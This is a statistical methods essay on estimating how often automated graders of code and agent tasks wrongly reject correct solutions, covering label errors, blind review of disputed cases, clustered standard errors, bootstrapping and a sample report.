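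Models from different families share errors too, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found, but mixing families still helps somewhat. In a second test by Wu and colleagues, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions had an error of 10.1%, and two of them combined with two by a Qwen3 model had 7.5%. (Four DeepSeek-R1 solutions had an error of only 5.6% in the first test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so only comparisons within each test are safe.)

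Human solutions can also agree on a wrong output. Xie and colleagues took their expected outputs from eight accepted human solutions per problem, and one agent's tests at first flagged 729 accepted submissions as faulty. They then checked each flag against the majority output of 80 accepted submissions. In 125 cases, 123 of them in a single problem, the majority matched the flagged submission, so about a sixth of the original flags were false. In a separate experiment on Codeforces problems, several model-written solutions gave the same wrong output on 15 inputs and outvoted the human solutions. The researchers confirmed that the human output was correct by brute force where they could, and otherwise by reasoning about the problem.

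An error rate of 5.27% is also more serious than it sounds, because it counts individual outputs. Each problem had 20 tests, and a single wrong expected output can make a suite reject every correct solution. If the wrong outputs were scattered at random, 66% of the suites would contain at least one (1 − 0.9473²⁰). The wrong outputs probably cluster on hard problems, which would make the true share lower, but it can't be less than 5.27%.

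Wu and colleagues then used the voted tests to choose the best solution to each problem. The chosen solutions failed an average of 7.85% of the known tests, which the paper reports as their error rate. Only 85.0% of them passed all 20 known tests, so 15% of a pool built from them would be wrong.

### Correcting for wrong solutions in the pool

If the size of the label error is roughly known, a simple formula removes its effect. Let *e* be the share of the pool that is really incorrect, *t* the rate at which the grader rejects those incorrect solutions, and *F* the false-negative rate. The correct solutions make up 1 − *e* of the pool, and the grader rejects a share *F* of them. The observed rejection rate is therefore

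*r* = (1 − *e*)*F* + *et*,

and solving for *F* gives

*F* = (*r* − *et*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

Suppose a grader rejects 5% of a pool, 3% of the pool is incorrect, and the grader catches 95% of incorrect solutions. Then

*F* = (0.05 − 0.03 × 0.95) ÷ 0.97 = 0.0215 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.2%.

In a pool of 1,000 solutions, the grader rejects 50. Thirty of the 1,000 are incorrect, and the grader rejects about 28 or 29 of those. More than half of the apparent false rejections are therefore correct rejections.

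The result is very sensitive to *e*. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of label error lowers *F* by nearly a whole point.

| Incorrect share of the pool (*e*) | *F* if the grader catches 95% | *F* if the grader catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 6% | below zero | 1.5% |

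A negative result means at least one assumed value is wrong. *F* can't be below zero, so *e* can't exceed *r*/*t*, which is 5.3% in the middle column.

The formula is exact if *e* and *t* are the values for this particular pool, but people usually have to take both from other data. This is risky for *t* because one label source has already accepted the incorrect solutions in the pool, so they are probably harder to catch than ordinary wrong answers. In Xie and colleagues' results, the agents' tests caught 92% to 93% of the faulty submissions that AtCoder had rejected. No single agent's tests caught more than 597 (66%) of the 906 faulty submissions that AtCoder had accepted, and one agent's caught only 57%. This is why there is a 60% column. If the grader and the label source share many tests, *t* could be close to zero, and the correction would hardly change the result.

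Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect reference standard. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two established corrections that need the reference's error rates. Their comparison includes the assumption of conditional independence, which means that among patients with the same true condition, an error by the reference doesn't make an error by the new test more likely. For graders, this would mean that a grader is no more likely to accept an incorrect solution when the label source has also accepted it. The AtCoder results suggest that the grader is more likely to accept such a solution.

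Borrowing *e* is risky too, because it depends on who wrote the solutions as well as on the label source. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for the true number of patients with a disease. If a label source recognises every correct solution and also passes a share *m* of the incorrect ones, the formula reduces to

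number correct = [(1 − *m*) × all candidates − candidates labelled incorrect] ÷ (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 5% and the source labels 335 of a weak solver's 1,000 candidates correct, then (950 − 665) ÷ 0.95 = 300 are actually correct. The other 35 are wrong, so *e* is 35 ÷ 335, or 10.4%. If the source labels 905 of a strong solver's 1,000 candidates correct, 900 are actually correct and *e* is 0.6%.

The correction hardly changes a high rejection rate. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the CodeContests tests rejected 46.3% of accepted submissions. If 3% of those submissions were wrong (*e*) and the tests caught 95% of the wrong ones (*t*), the corrected rate would still be 44.8%. The correction matters much more for the 1.2% they reported on newer problems. If only 1% of those accepted submissions were wrong and the tests caught 60% of them, half of the 1.2% would be label error. For rates this low,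 reading the rejected solutions is better than relying on borrowed values of *e* and *t*.

### When the label source is too strict

The formula doesn't account for correct solutions that the label source rejected. Suppose 1,000 people write correct programs for the word-count task. Of these, 800 keep tied words in order of first appearance and 200 sort them alphabetically. The labels come from a separate test suite. Its author and the grader's author used different inputs, but both took their expected lists from the reference solution, which keeps tied words in order of first appearance. Both suites contain ties, so both reject all 200 alphabetical programs.

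The label source admits the other 800 programs to the pool. The grader rejects 8 of them for unrelated reasons, so the measured false-negative rate is 8/800, or 1.0%. The true rate is 208/1,000, or 20.8%. Every program in the pool is correct, so *e* is zero and the correction doesn't change the measured rate.

More generally, if the label source keeps a share *s* of the correct solutions, and the grader rejects a share *G* of those it lost, then

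true rate = *s* × measured rate + (1 − *s*) × *G*.

In the example, this is 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Nobody can estimate *s* or *G* from the pool, because the missing solutions aren't in it. The only remedy is to examine a sample of the solutions the label source rejected, preferably including some written to use permitted choices.

Many label sources have this bias. HumanEval+ compares each program's output with that of one reference solution, so a program that gives a different but permitted output may be missing from Chen and colleagues' pool of 1,560 correct programs. Liu and colleagues removed one cause by writing explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 exercises, which keeps the tests from including inputs for which any behavior is correct. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), which builds on the same testing code, adds custom checks for problems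 with more than one right answer.

Other researchers drop such problems. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded every problem that needs a special checker, and Xie and colleagues left out problems with several valid outputs. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the kind of problem where Shi and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests were most likely to reject correct work.

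Voting can exclude correct solutions even when every program in the vote is correct. If five of eight correct programs keep tied words in order of first appearance and the other three sort them alphabetically, the vote labels those three as wrong.

### Six checks on the labels in VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues labelled each test solution when they constructed it, based on the task's requirements and the change they had made. They then applied six checks to these labels and to the original benchmarks' graders, which they call source verifiers.

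| Check | What it requires | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The source grader's verdict matches the label | A wrong label or a faulty source grader |
| Repeatability | The source grader gives the same verdict when run again from the same state | A verdict that depends on chance |
| Provenance | Each verdict is tied to the exact solution and grader version that produced it | A label attached to the wrong file, or an outdated verdict |
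| Consistency | Solutions that look identical to the grader don't have opposite labels | A wrong label, or information missing from the grader's input |
| Trivial baselines | The test set exposes graders that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference | A weak test set |
| Mutation | After someone alters one check in the source grader, at least one verdict changes | A weak test set |

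Only replay and consistency test whether a label is right. Repeatability catches unstable verdicts, and provenance catches bookkeeping errors. Either problem can produce wrong labels, but a test set could pass both checks and still have wrong labels because someone misunderstood the task.

Replay is limited because a label and a source grader can agree and both be wrong, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. They settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements. In the final benchmark, the labels and source graders agree on all 4,993 solutions, so the source graders accept every solution labelled correct. If a source grader wrongly rejects a permitted variant that nobody thought to construct, the benchmark does not include that error.

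The screening excluded 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the source material:

- Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, lost all 37 of its tasks. In 35 of them, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another treated a browser that failed to start as evidence that a web page was safe, and the last gave opposite verdicts on the same solution.
- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests calls to software tools, lost five tasks. Their answer keys conflicted with the rules on leaving out arguments that have default values.
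- SWE-bench Verified lost three tasks because its grader misread some test output and gave full credit to an empty report, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

So in at least 39 of the 45 tasks, the source grader could accept work it should have rejected. Anyone who had used those graders to label solutions would have put wrong ones into the pool and perhaps blamed the new grader for rejecting them.

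The mutation check needs adapting for a study of false rejections. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 alterations, mostly by removing a requirement or making a condition always true, and the test sets detected all of them. These alterations mainly make the grader more lenient, so they test whether the pool has enough incorrect solutions. To test whether it has enough correct ones, one could instead add a requirement, such as alphabetical order for ties, and see whether any correct solution now fails. If none does, the pool can't expose a grader with that fault. The trivial baselines don't replace this test, because a solution that differs from the reference only in formatting exposes a grader that accepts only the reference.

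### Reviewing disputed cases

When the label source and the grader disagree, a reviewer has to decide which is right. Reviewers who know that a solution failed tend to look for a reason, and they can usually find one. The following procedure makes this bias less likely.

1. **Read the specification first.** Before seeing any solution, each reviewer writes down what the task requires and what it leaves open. They shouldn't see the reference solution yet, because its arbitrary choices can easily look like requirements.
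2. **Hide the verdicts.** Reviewers don't see the grader's verdict, the expected output or the original label. The disputed solutions should be mixed with some that both the label source and the grader accepted, and some that both rejected. Otherwise the reviewers know that every case is in dispute. The solutions that both rejected are also the only ones that can reveal a permitted variant lost in the way described above.
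3. **Name the violated requirement.** A reviewer who calls a solution incorrect must quote the words it violates and, for a program, give a valid input on which it fails. "Differs from the reference" isn't enough. Someone should check the input too. Xie and colleagues dropped 1,094 flagged submissions because every input that broke them was one the problem statement ruled out.
4. **Allow "ambiguous" as an answer.** If the specification supports two readings and the solution is right under only one, the reviewer says so and states both.
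5. **Use two reviewers who work separately.** If they still disagree after comparing the words they quoted, the case counts as ambiguous.

Xie and colleagues used a similar check on the 589 faulty submissions found by one agent's tests. A language model wrote a new solution to each problem without seeing the expected outputs, and the new solutions' outputs matched all of them. People also reviewed a sample of 203 findings from all five agents and overturned none. The researchers didn't judge programs that were merely slow, because whether a slow program counts as wrong depends on what the problem's author intended, which they had no way to find out.

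When some cases are ambiguous, the report should give the false-negative rate as a range and state the number of ambiguous cases. Suppose a grader rejects 50 of 1,000 solutions, and reviewers find that 18 of those 50 are correct, 26 are incorrect and 6 are ambiguous. Assume that the 950 accepted solutions are all correct. If the ambiguous solutions count as incorrect, the false-negative rate is 18 ÷ (950 + 18), or 1.9%. If they count as correct, it is 24 ÷ (950 + 24), or 2.5%.

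The range can be much wider. The reviewers in the PatchDiff study judged 4 of 77 patches correct and couldn't decide about 51, so the share of correct patches could be anywhere from 5% to 71%. To narrow this range, someone would have to clarify the specifications and then relabel the patches. Collecting more patches of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

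## Calculating the rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a team tests the graders of 200 programming tasks. Each task has its own grader and ten correct solutions, making 2,000 solutions in all. Twelve graders reject all ten of their solutions, 20 reject exactly one, and the other 168 reject none. That makes 12 × 10 + 20 = 140 false rejections.

### Four rates from the same verdicts

Let *T* be the number of tasks. Task *t* has *nₜ* correct solutions, and its grader rejects *xₜ* of them.

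| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Σ*xₜ* ÷ Σ*nₜ* | 140 ÷ 2,000 = 7.0% |
| Task-averaged | Σ(*xₜ* ÷ *nₜ*) ÷ *T* | (12 × 100% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 200 = 7.0% |
| Share of tasks with any false rejection | (tasks with *xₜ* ≥ 1) ÷ *T* | 32 ÷ 200 = 16% |
| Stratified | Σ*Wₕrₕ*, where group *h* has rate *rₕ* and weight *Wₕ* | Depends on the weights |

The pooled and task-averaged rates agree here only because every task has ten solutions. Suppose the 12 bad graders belong to hard tasks, for which the team found just two correct solutions each. The pooled rate would fall to 44 ÷ 1,904, or 2.3%, while the task-averaged rate would stay at 7.0%. The pooled rate gives most weight to the tasks that are easiest to solve, so the task-averaged rate is usually the better main figure to report when the number of solutions varies between tasks. In VerifierBench, the graders written by GPT-6-astra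 failed to accept 35.4% of the correct solutions when all solutions were pooled, and 32.6% when Yin and colleagues averaged over tasks.

The measured share of affected tasks rises with the number of solutions tested per task. A grader that rejects one correct solution in ten will still accept all ten in a random sample of ten correct solutions 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the 16% is a minimum.

A stratified rate weights the rejection rate for each source of solutions by that source's share of the population the rate is meant to describe. Suppose people wrote four of the ten solutions to each task and models wrote six. The 12 bad graders reject every solution, and of the 20 single rejections, 14 are of human solutions and 6 are of model solutions. The rejection rates are then 62 ÷ 800 = 7.75% for human solutions and 78 ÷ 1,200 = 6.5% for model solutions. If models will write 90% of the solutions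 in actual use, the stratified rate is 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 7.75%, or 6.6%.

The graders fall into two very different groups, which none of these figures makes obvious. The graders other than those 12 reject 20 of 1,880 correct solutions, or 1.1%. A report should give this rate next to the 7.0% and state how many graders the 1.1% excludes.

### Crashes, timeouts and inconsistent verdicts

How a crash should be counted depends on what failed. A solution that exceeds a time limit in the specification is incorrect and doesn't belong in the pool. If the grader's own code or the machine running it fails, the result is a missing verdict.

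Missing verdicts can change which grader looks better. Two of the models that wrote graders for Yin and colleagues had these results on the 1,566 correct solutions:

| Author of the graders | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Rejected, share of all | Rejected or no verdict, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 1,012 | 545 | 9 | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 997 | 325 | 244 | 20.8% | 36.3% |

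DeepSeek's graders look much better if only explicit rejections count, and slightly worse if missing verdicts count too. As with the answer checkers that crashed on sets and fractions, the last column is the one that matters for training, while the separate counts help with repairs. Dropping the missing cases from the denominator is the worst choice, because the solutions that crash a grader may well be the unusual ones. Some explicit rejections may also be crashes, because some graders catch their own internal errors and return "fail".

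Counting a timeout as a rejection also overstates how well a grader catches incorrect work. On one Django task, the grader written by Kimi K3 timed out on one correct patch and five incorrect ones. If each timeout counts as a rejection, the grader is recorded as catching five incorrect patches that it never finished checking.

Retrying after a missing verdict is reasonable if the rule is fixed in advance and the number of retries is reported. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of investment-banking work. The paper's own judge, Gandalf, retries only the criteria for which it returned no usable verdict. Retrying rejections would be a mistake. If a judge rejects correct work at random 10% of the time, retrying every rejection once lowers the measured rate to 1%.

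When a grader's verdicts vary between runs, the rate can be calculated by running every solution the same number of times and taking the fraction of all runs that end in rejection, so a solution rejected in one of three runs counts as a third of a rejection. For the same judge that randomly rejects 10% of correct solutions, three runs give 10% on average, which is the rate a user would see when relying on single verdicts. Taking the majority verdict gives 2.8%, and counting every solution rejected at least once gives 27%. The majority figure is right only if users of the grader will also take the majority verdict of three runs.

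### Why 2,000 solutions carry the information of about 230

If the 2,000 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the pooled rate *r* would be

SE = √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 2,000) = 0.57 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. This calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on the same task are strongly correlated. If a grader has rejected the first three correct solutions to a task, it will probably reject the fourth.

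Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for test questions that come in related groups. Applied to graders, with each task as a group, his formula is nearly the same as

SE = √(Σ(*xₜ* − *nₜr*)²) ÷ *n*.

The term in brackets is the number of solutions a grader rejected minus the number it would have rejected at the average rate. At 7.0%, that average is 0.7 of the ten. The sum of squares is therefore

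12 × (10 − 0.7)² + 20 × (1 − 0.7)² + 168 × (0 − 0.7)² = 1,122,

and the standard error is √1,122 ÷ 2,000, or 1.67 points. The 95% margin is 3.3 points, three times the first answer, and the interval runs from 3.7% to 10.3%. Almost all of the sum comes from the 12 bad graders.

The effective sample size is the number of independent solutions that would give the same standard error:

*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ SE² = 0.0651 ÷ 0.00028, or about 230.

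That is only slightly more than the number of tasks. With *m* solutions per task and a correlation ρ between verdicts on the same task, the effective size is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The correlation in the example is about 0.85. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated attempts at the same task. That figure describes agents' attempts rather than graders' verdicts, but even at 0.48, 2,000 solutions with ten per task would have an effective size of about 380.

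The adjustment for clustering varies a lot, so each study has to calculate its own. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones on one reading-comprehension test, 1.88 times on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 times on another reading test. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. A study of a grader would report, for example, "2,000 solutions to 200 tasks".

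### Comparing two sources on the same tasks

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. The 95% intervals for the rejection rate are 4.4% to 11.1% for human solutions and 3.2% to 9.8% for model solutions. Both are wide because of the same 12 bad graders, which affect the two rates similarly, so the large overlap doesn't show that the 1.25-point difference is noise.

The better calculation subtracts one rate from the other within each task and measures how the differences vary. The difference is zero for each of the 12 tasks, and the variation comes only from the 20 tasks with a single rejection. The margin is about 1.0 point, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.2 points for the difference. If the two rates had come from separate sets of tasks, the margin would have been 4.7 points. It is therefore worth collecting solutions from every source for the same tasks.

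### Resampling tasks

Bootstrapping gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. It draws 200 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. It then recalculates the rate and repeats the process thousands of times.

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

rejected = np.array([10] * 12 + [1] * 20 + [0] * 168)
correct = np.full(200, 10)

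rates = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    draw = rng.integers(0, 200, size=200)
    rates.append(rejected[draw].sum() / correct[draw].sum())

print(np.percentile(rates, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The resulting interval is roughly 3.9% to 10.5%. It is slightly lopsided because the estimate depends mainly on how many of the 12 bad graders each draw contains. The same loop works for a stratified rate, a task-averaged rate or a difference between sources.

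All the solutions to a task must stay together in each draw. Resampling the 2,000 solutions individually would again give the misleading margin of 1.1 points. As *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out, resampling in groups doesn't change how the estimate weights individual items. Someone who wants every task to count equally still has to calculate the task-averaged rate for each draw.

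Tasks from the same code repository can also be related, since they may share test helpers, and a fault in one helper can cause errors in all of their graders. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards, uses three resampling methods, each for a different assumption. It draws individual tasks if tasks are unrelated, draws tasks within each repository if the mix of repositories is fixed, and draws whole repositories if tasks in the same repository share effects. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier contained 13 models with the first method and 4 with the third. The study treats the third method as a stress test because the benchmark has only 12 repositories, too few for a reliable interval.

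Small samples are a problem for all of these methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small test results with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. For independent data, the paper recommends either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula in standard statistics packages that gives sensible results when the rate is near zero.

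When the questions came in groups, neither the clustered formula nor the bootstrap was reliable on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate did well at every sample size tested. Applied to graders, this model gives each task *t* a rejection rate θₜ, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate. The grader then rejects each correct solution to the task with probability θₜ. A beta distribution can put most of its weight near 0 and 1, which suits a mixture of sound and all-reject graders. The model is worth the extra effort when there are a few dozen tasks.

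### How concentrated false rejections are in practice

The 12 bad graders cause 120 of the 140 false rejections, or 86%. The share was higher in VerifierBench, where Yin and colleagues examined task-by-task records for graders written by nine models. All-reject graders caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections, depending on the model.

The range is the same if every task counts equally, so the concentration isn't an effect of a few tasks with many solutions. It also appeared in the separate batch of GPT-6-astra graders:

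| Agent program and reasoning effort | All-reject graders, of 222 | False rejections they caused | False-negative rate, all graders | False-negative rate, other graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, low | 75 | 551 of 587 | 37.5% | 3.5% |
| Pi, high | 70 | 529 of 554 | 35.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code, low | 68 | 515 of 552 | 35.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code, high | 70 | 535 of 564 | 36.0% | 2.8% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published counts because every grader in this batch returned a verdict on all 1,566 correct solutions. Around a third of the graders are useless, and the rest reject about 3% of the correct solutions in the benchmark, so the headline rate of about 36% describes hardly any individual grader.

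These records come from graders that models wrote without a reference solution. If every grader in a benchmark accepts its reference solution, none of them rejects everything, so the benchmark's false rejections may be less concentrated in a few graders.

### More tasks or more solutions per task

Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation within each question. For a false-negative rate with *m* solutions to each of *T* tasks,

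variance = (*B* + *W* ÷ *m*) ÷ *T*,

where *B* is the variance of the true rejection rate from one task to another and *W* is the average variance of a single verdict within a task. The example gives *B* ≈ 0.055 and *W* ≈ 0.010. Increasing *m* reduces only the smaller term.

| Tasks | Correct solutions per task | Total solutions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.3 points |
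| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

The first three rows show that the team could have skipped nine tenths of its solutions and still had almost the same margin of error. A hundredfold increase in solutions would have narrowed the margin by about a quarter of a point. To estimate the rate for tasks of this kind in general, the team should add tasks.

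New tasks usually cost more than new solutions. For a fixed budget, the best number of solutions per task is

*m* = √((cost of a task ÷ cost of a solution) × (*W* ÷ *B*)).

If a new task costs 20 times as much as a new solution, this gives √(20 × 0.18), or about two. A small pilot study can supply rough values of *W* and *B*.

Extra solutions per task help more in three situations. The first is when only the 200 tasks matter, for example because they make up a finished benchmark and nobody wants to generalise to other tasks. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, so *B* drops out of the formula and the margin for the existing 2,000 solutions is only about 0.4 points. More solutions will reduce it further.

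Testing several solutions per task also helps when the aim is to repair graders. One solution per task can't distinguish a grader that rejects everything from one that rejects only a single approach, and it will miss most graders of the latter kind. Finally, *W* may be larger than *B* once the all-reject graders are gone. In the example, rejections by the other 188 graders show no sign of clustering, so another solution to an old task improves the estimate of their 1.1% rejection rate about as much as a solution to a new one.

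A practical order is to run one correct solution for each task, repair or remove any grader that rejects it, and then use the remaining budget for varied solutions. The rate for the original graders should be calculated from the verdicts recorded before the repairs.

### What zero rejections shows

A grader that accepts all 30 correct solutions in a pool has a measured false-negative rate of 0%. The ordinary formula then gives a margin of error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample contains only acceptances. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show that such intervals can make an uncertain estimate look certain.

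If the true rate is *F*, the chance that *n* independent solutions all pass is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 solutions the limit is 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, approximates it as 3 ÷ *n*, or 10%. The exact formula also works for other confidence levels, with 0.01 in place of 0.05 for 99%, a flexibility that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* counts in favour of exact calculation. (Software often reports a two-sided interval, whose upper end for 0 of 30 is between 11% and 12%.)

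The same reasoning shows how many solutions it takes to find a fault. If a fault affects a share *d* of correct solutions, the chance of seeing at least one rejection among *n* independent solutions is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Share of correct solutions affected | Independent solutions needed for a 95% chance of a rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

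Both calculations need independent solutions from the population of interest. If a model always breaks ties alphabetically, thirty samples from it test the grader's treatment of ties only once. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. For a solution pool, this means checking whether any solution made the choices that the grader might reject.

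Clustering also affects the rule of three. If the grader had rejected none of the 2,000 solutions to the 200 tasks, the rule would give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. That assumes the 2,000 verdicts are independent, and without any rejections we can't estimate how strongly verdicts on the same task are correlated. Using one solution from each task gives a safer limit of 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%.

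### Estimating how much is still unseen

A tester who has sorted the solutions to a task by approach can estimate how often the next solution will use an approach that isn't in the pool. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher. If *f₁* approaches occur exactly once among *n* solutions, the Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next solution uses a new approach ≈ *f₁* ÷ *n*.

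Suppose 40 solutions to a task use ten approaches. Four of these occur 15, 10, 6 and 3 times, and the other six occur once each. Dividing the six one-offs by the 40 solutions gives an estimate that about 15% of solutions in the population use an approach that the pool doesn't contain. Many one-offs suggest a long list of rare approaches, most of which haven't turned up yet. If every approach had occurred several times, the estimate would be zero.

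*STADS* (2018) applies the method to automated software testing, where the "species" are kinds of program behaviour and the estimate is the chance that the next test input triggers a new one. It cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1 ÷ *n*. For 40 solutions, this bound guarantees only that the typical error is below 16 percentage points, so the 15% is a rough figure.

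The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The solutions are independent random draws from one population.** A pool from one model says nothing about approaches that only people use. Solutions that someone requested to fill gaps don't belong in the calculation, and neither do copies or rewrites of the same program.
- **The population doesn't change.** A model in training may drop old approaches and find new ones.
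- **The sorting rule is fixed beforehand and suits the purpose.** If every small difference in code makes a new approach, all 40 solutions are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. If the rule looks only at whether a program sorts its input, the estimate may be zero. For a grader, the useful differences are those that could affect its verdict.

The grader may accept approaches that don't appear in the sample. If it accepted all 40 solutions, the upper limit on its false-negative rate is 7.2%, well below 15%. The six approaches that appeared only once are the best available guide to how it treats the unseen ones, which are probably also rare. If it rejects two or three of the six, finding more rare approaches should be a priority.

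### Why the false-positive rate belongs in the report

A grader that accepts everything has a false-negative rate of zero. Making a grader more lenient can lower the rate, so a low rate means little unless the report also shows how often the grader accepts incorrect work. Of the weakest model's test suites that Chen and colleagues kept after their reference check, 43% were vacuous, so passing one was no evidence that a solution was correct.

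Single scores that combine both errors can hide a large change. Dücker and colleagues had human bankers judge 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks, such as whether a figure in a spreadsheet was right, and compared the verdicts of several automated judges. They ran Gandalf with two different models. Their counts give the following rates per criterion:

| Model behind Gandalf | F1 score | Wrongly rejects (of 1,633 criteria met) | Wrongly accepts (of 831 criteria not met) |
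|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 16.3% | 2.7% |

F1 combines how many unmet criteria a judge finds with how many of its "unmet" verdicts are right. The two scores are so close that the researchers couldn't establish a difference, but one judge wrongly rejects more than twice as often as the other, and wrongly accepts about a fifth as often. Someone who checks only F1 could swap the models without noticing. (The researchers treat "unmet" as the positive class, so what they call false positives are wrong rejections. It is worth checking this in any paper before copying its numbers.)

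All-reject graders also lower the measured false-positive rate. Suppose the team in the example also runs ten incorrect solutions per task, and the graders accept 90 of the 2,000, or 4.5%. The 12 all-reject graders reject all 120 of their incorrect solutions, but they would reject correct ones too. Among the other 188 graders, the rate is 90 ÷ 1,880, or 4.8%. The difference is small here, but it would be large in VerifierBench, where about a third of the graders in the GPT-6-astra batch reject everything.

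### A sample report

This report uses the numbers from the example, with invented details where the example gives none. The 90 wrong acceptances come from 45 tasks, two from each.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graders | 200 test suites, one per short Python task, version 1.3 |
| Grader author | Model A, which saw the specification and the reference solution |
| Population | Correct solutions to tasks of this kind, 40% by people and 60% by models |
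| Sources | Per task: four solutions by paid programmers, three by model B and three by model C. Neither model is related to A. |
| What the solvers saw | The specification only |
| Label source | Checkers that two engineers wrote from the specification and ran before the graders. Two reviewers read all 140 rejected solutions, mixed with 140 accepted ones and without the verdicts, and found no label errors. |
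| Exclusions | 14 of 214 tasks: nine with fewer than ten correct solutions, five with an ambiguous specification |
| Missing verdicts | Seven, all from machine failures. One retry produced a verdict each time. |
| False-negative rate | 140 of 2,000, or 7.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 10.3%). The task-averaged rate is the same. |
| Human solutions | 62 of 800, or 7.8% (4.4% to 11.1%) |
| Model solutions | 78 of 1,200, or 6.5% (3.2% to 9.8%) |
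| Difference, same tasks | 1.25 points (0.3 to 2.2) |
| Tasks with any false rejection | 32 of 200, or 16% (12% to 22%) |
| All-reject graders | 12 of 200, or 6% (3.5% to 10.2%), listed by task |
| False-negative rate, other 188 graders | 20 of 1,880, or 1.1% (0.6% to 1.5%) |
| False-positive rate | 90 of 2,000 incorrect solutions, or 4.5% (3.3% to 5.7%); 4.8% without the all-reject graders |
| Unseen approaches | About 15% on the one task with 40 solutions; not estimated elsewhere |
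| Method for intervals | Variation between tasks for rates over solutions, Wilson intervals for shares of tasks. The intervals don't include label errors. |

Excluding tasks can introduce more error than the reported interval covers. If the graders for the nine tasks excluded for having too few correct solutions all reject everything, the task-averaged rate over 209 tasks is (12 + 2 + 9) ÷ 209, or 11.0%, which is above the interval's upper end.
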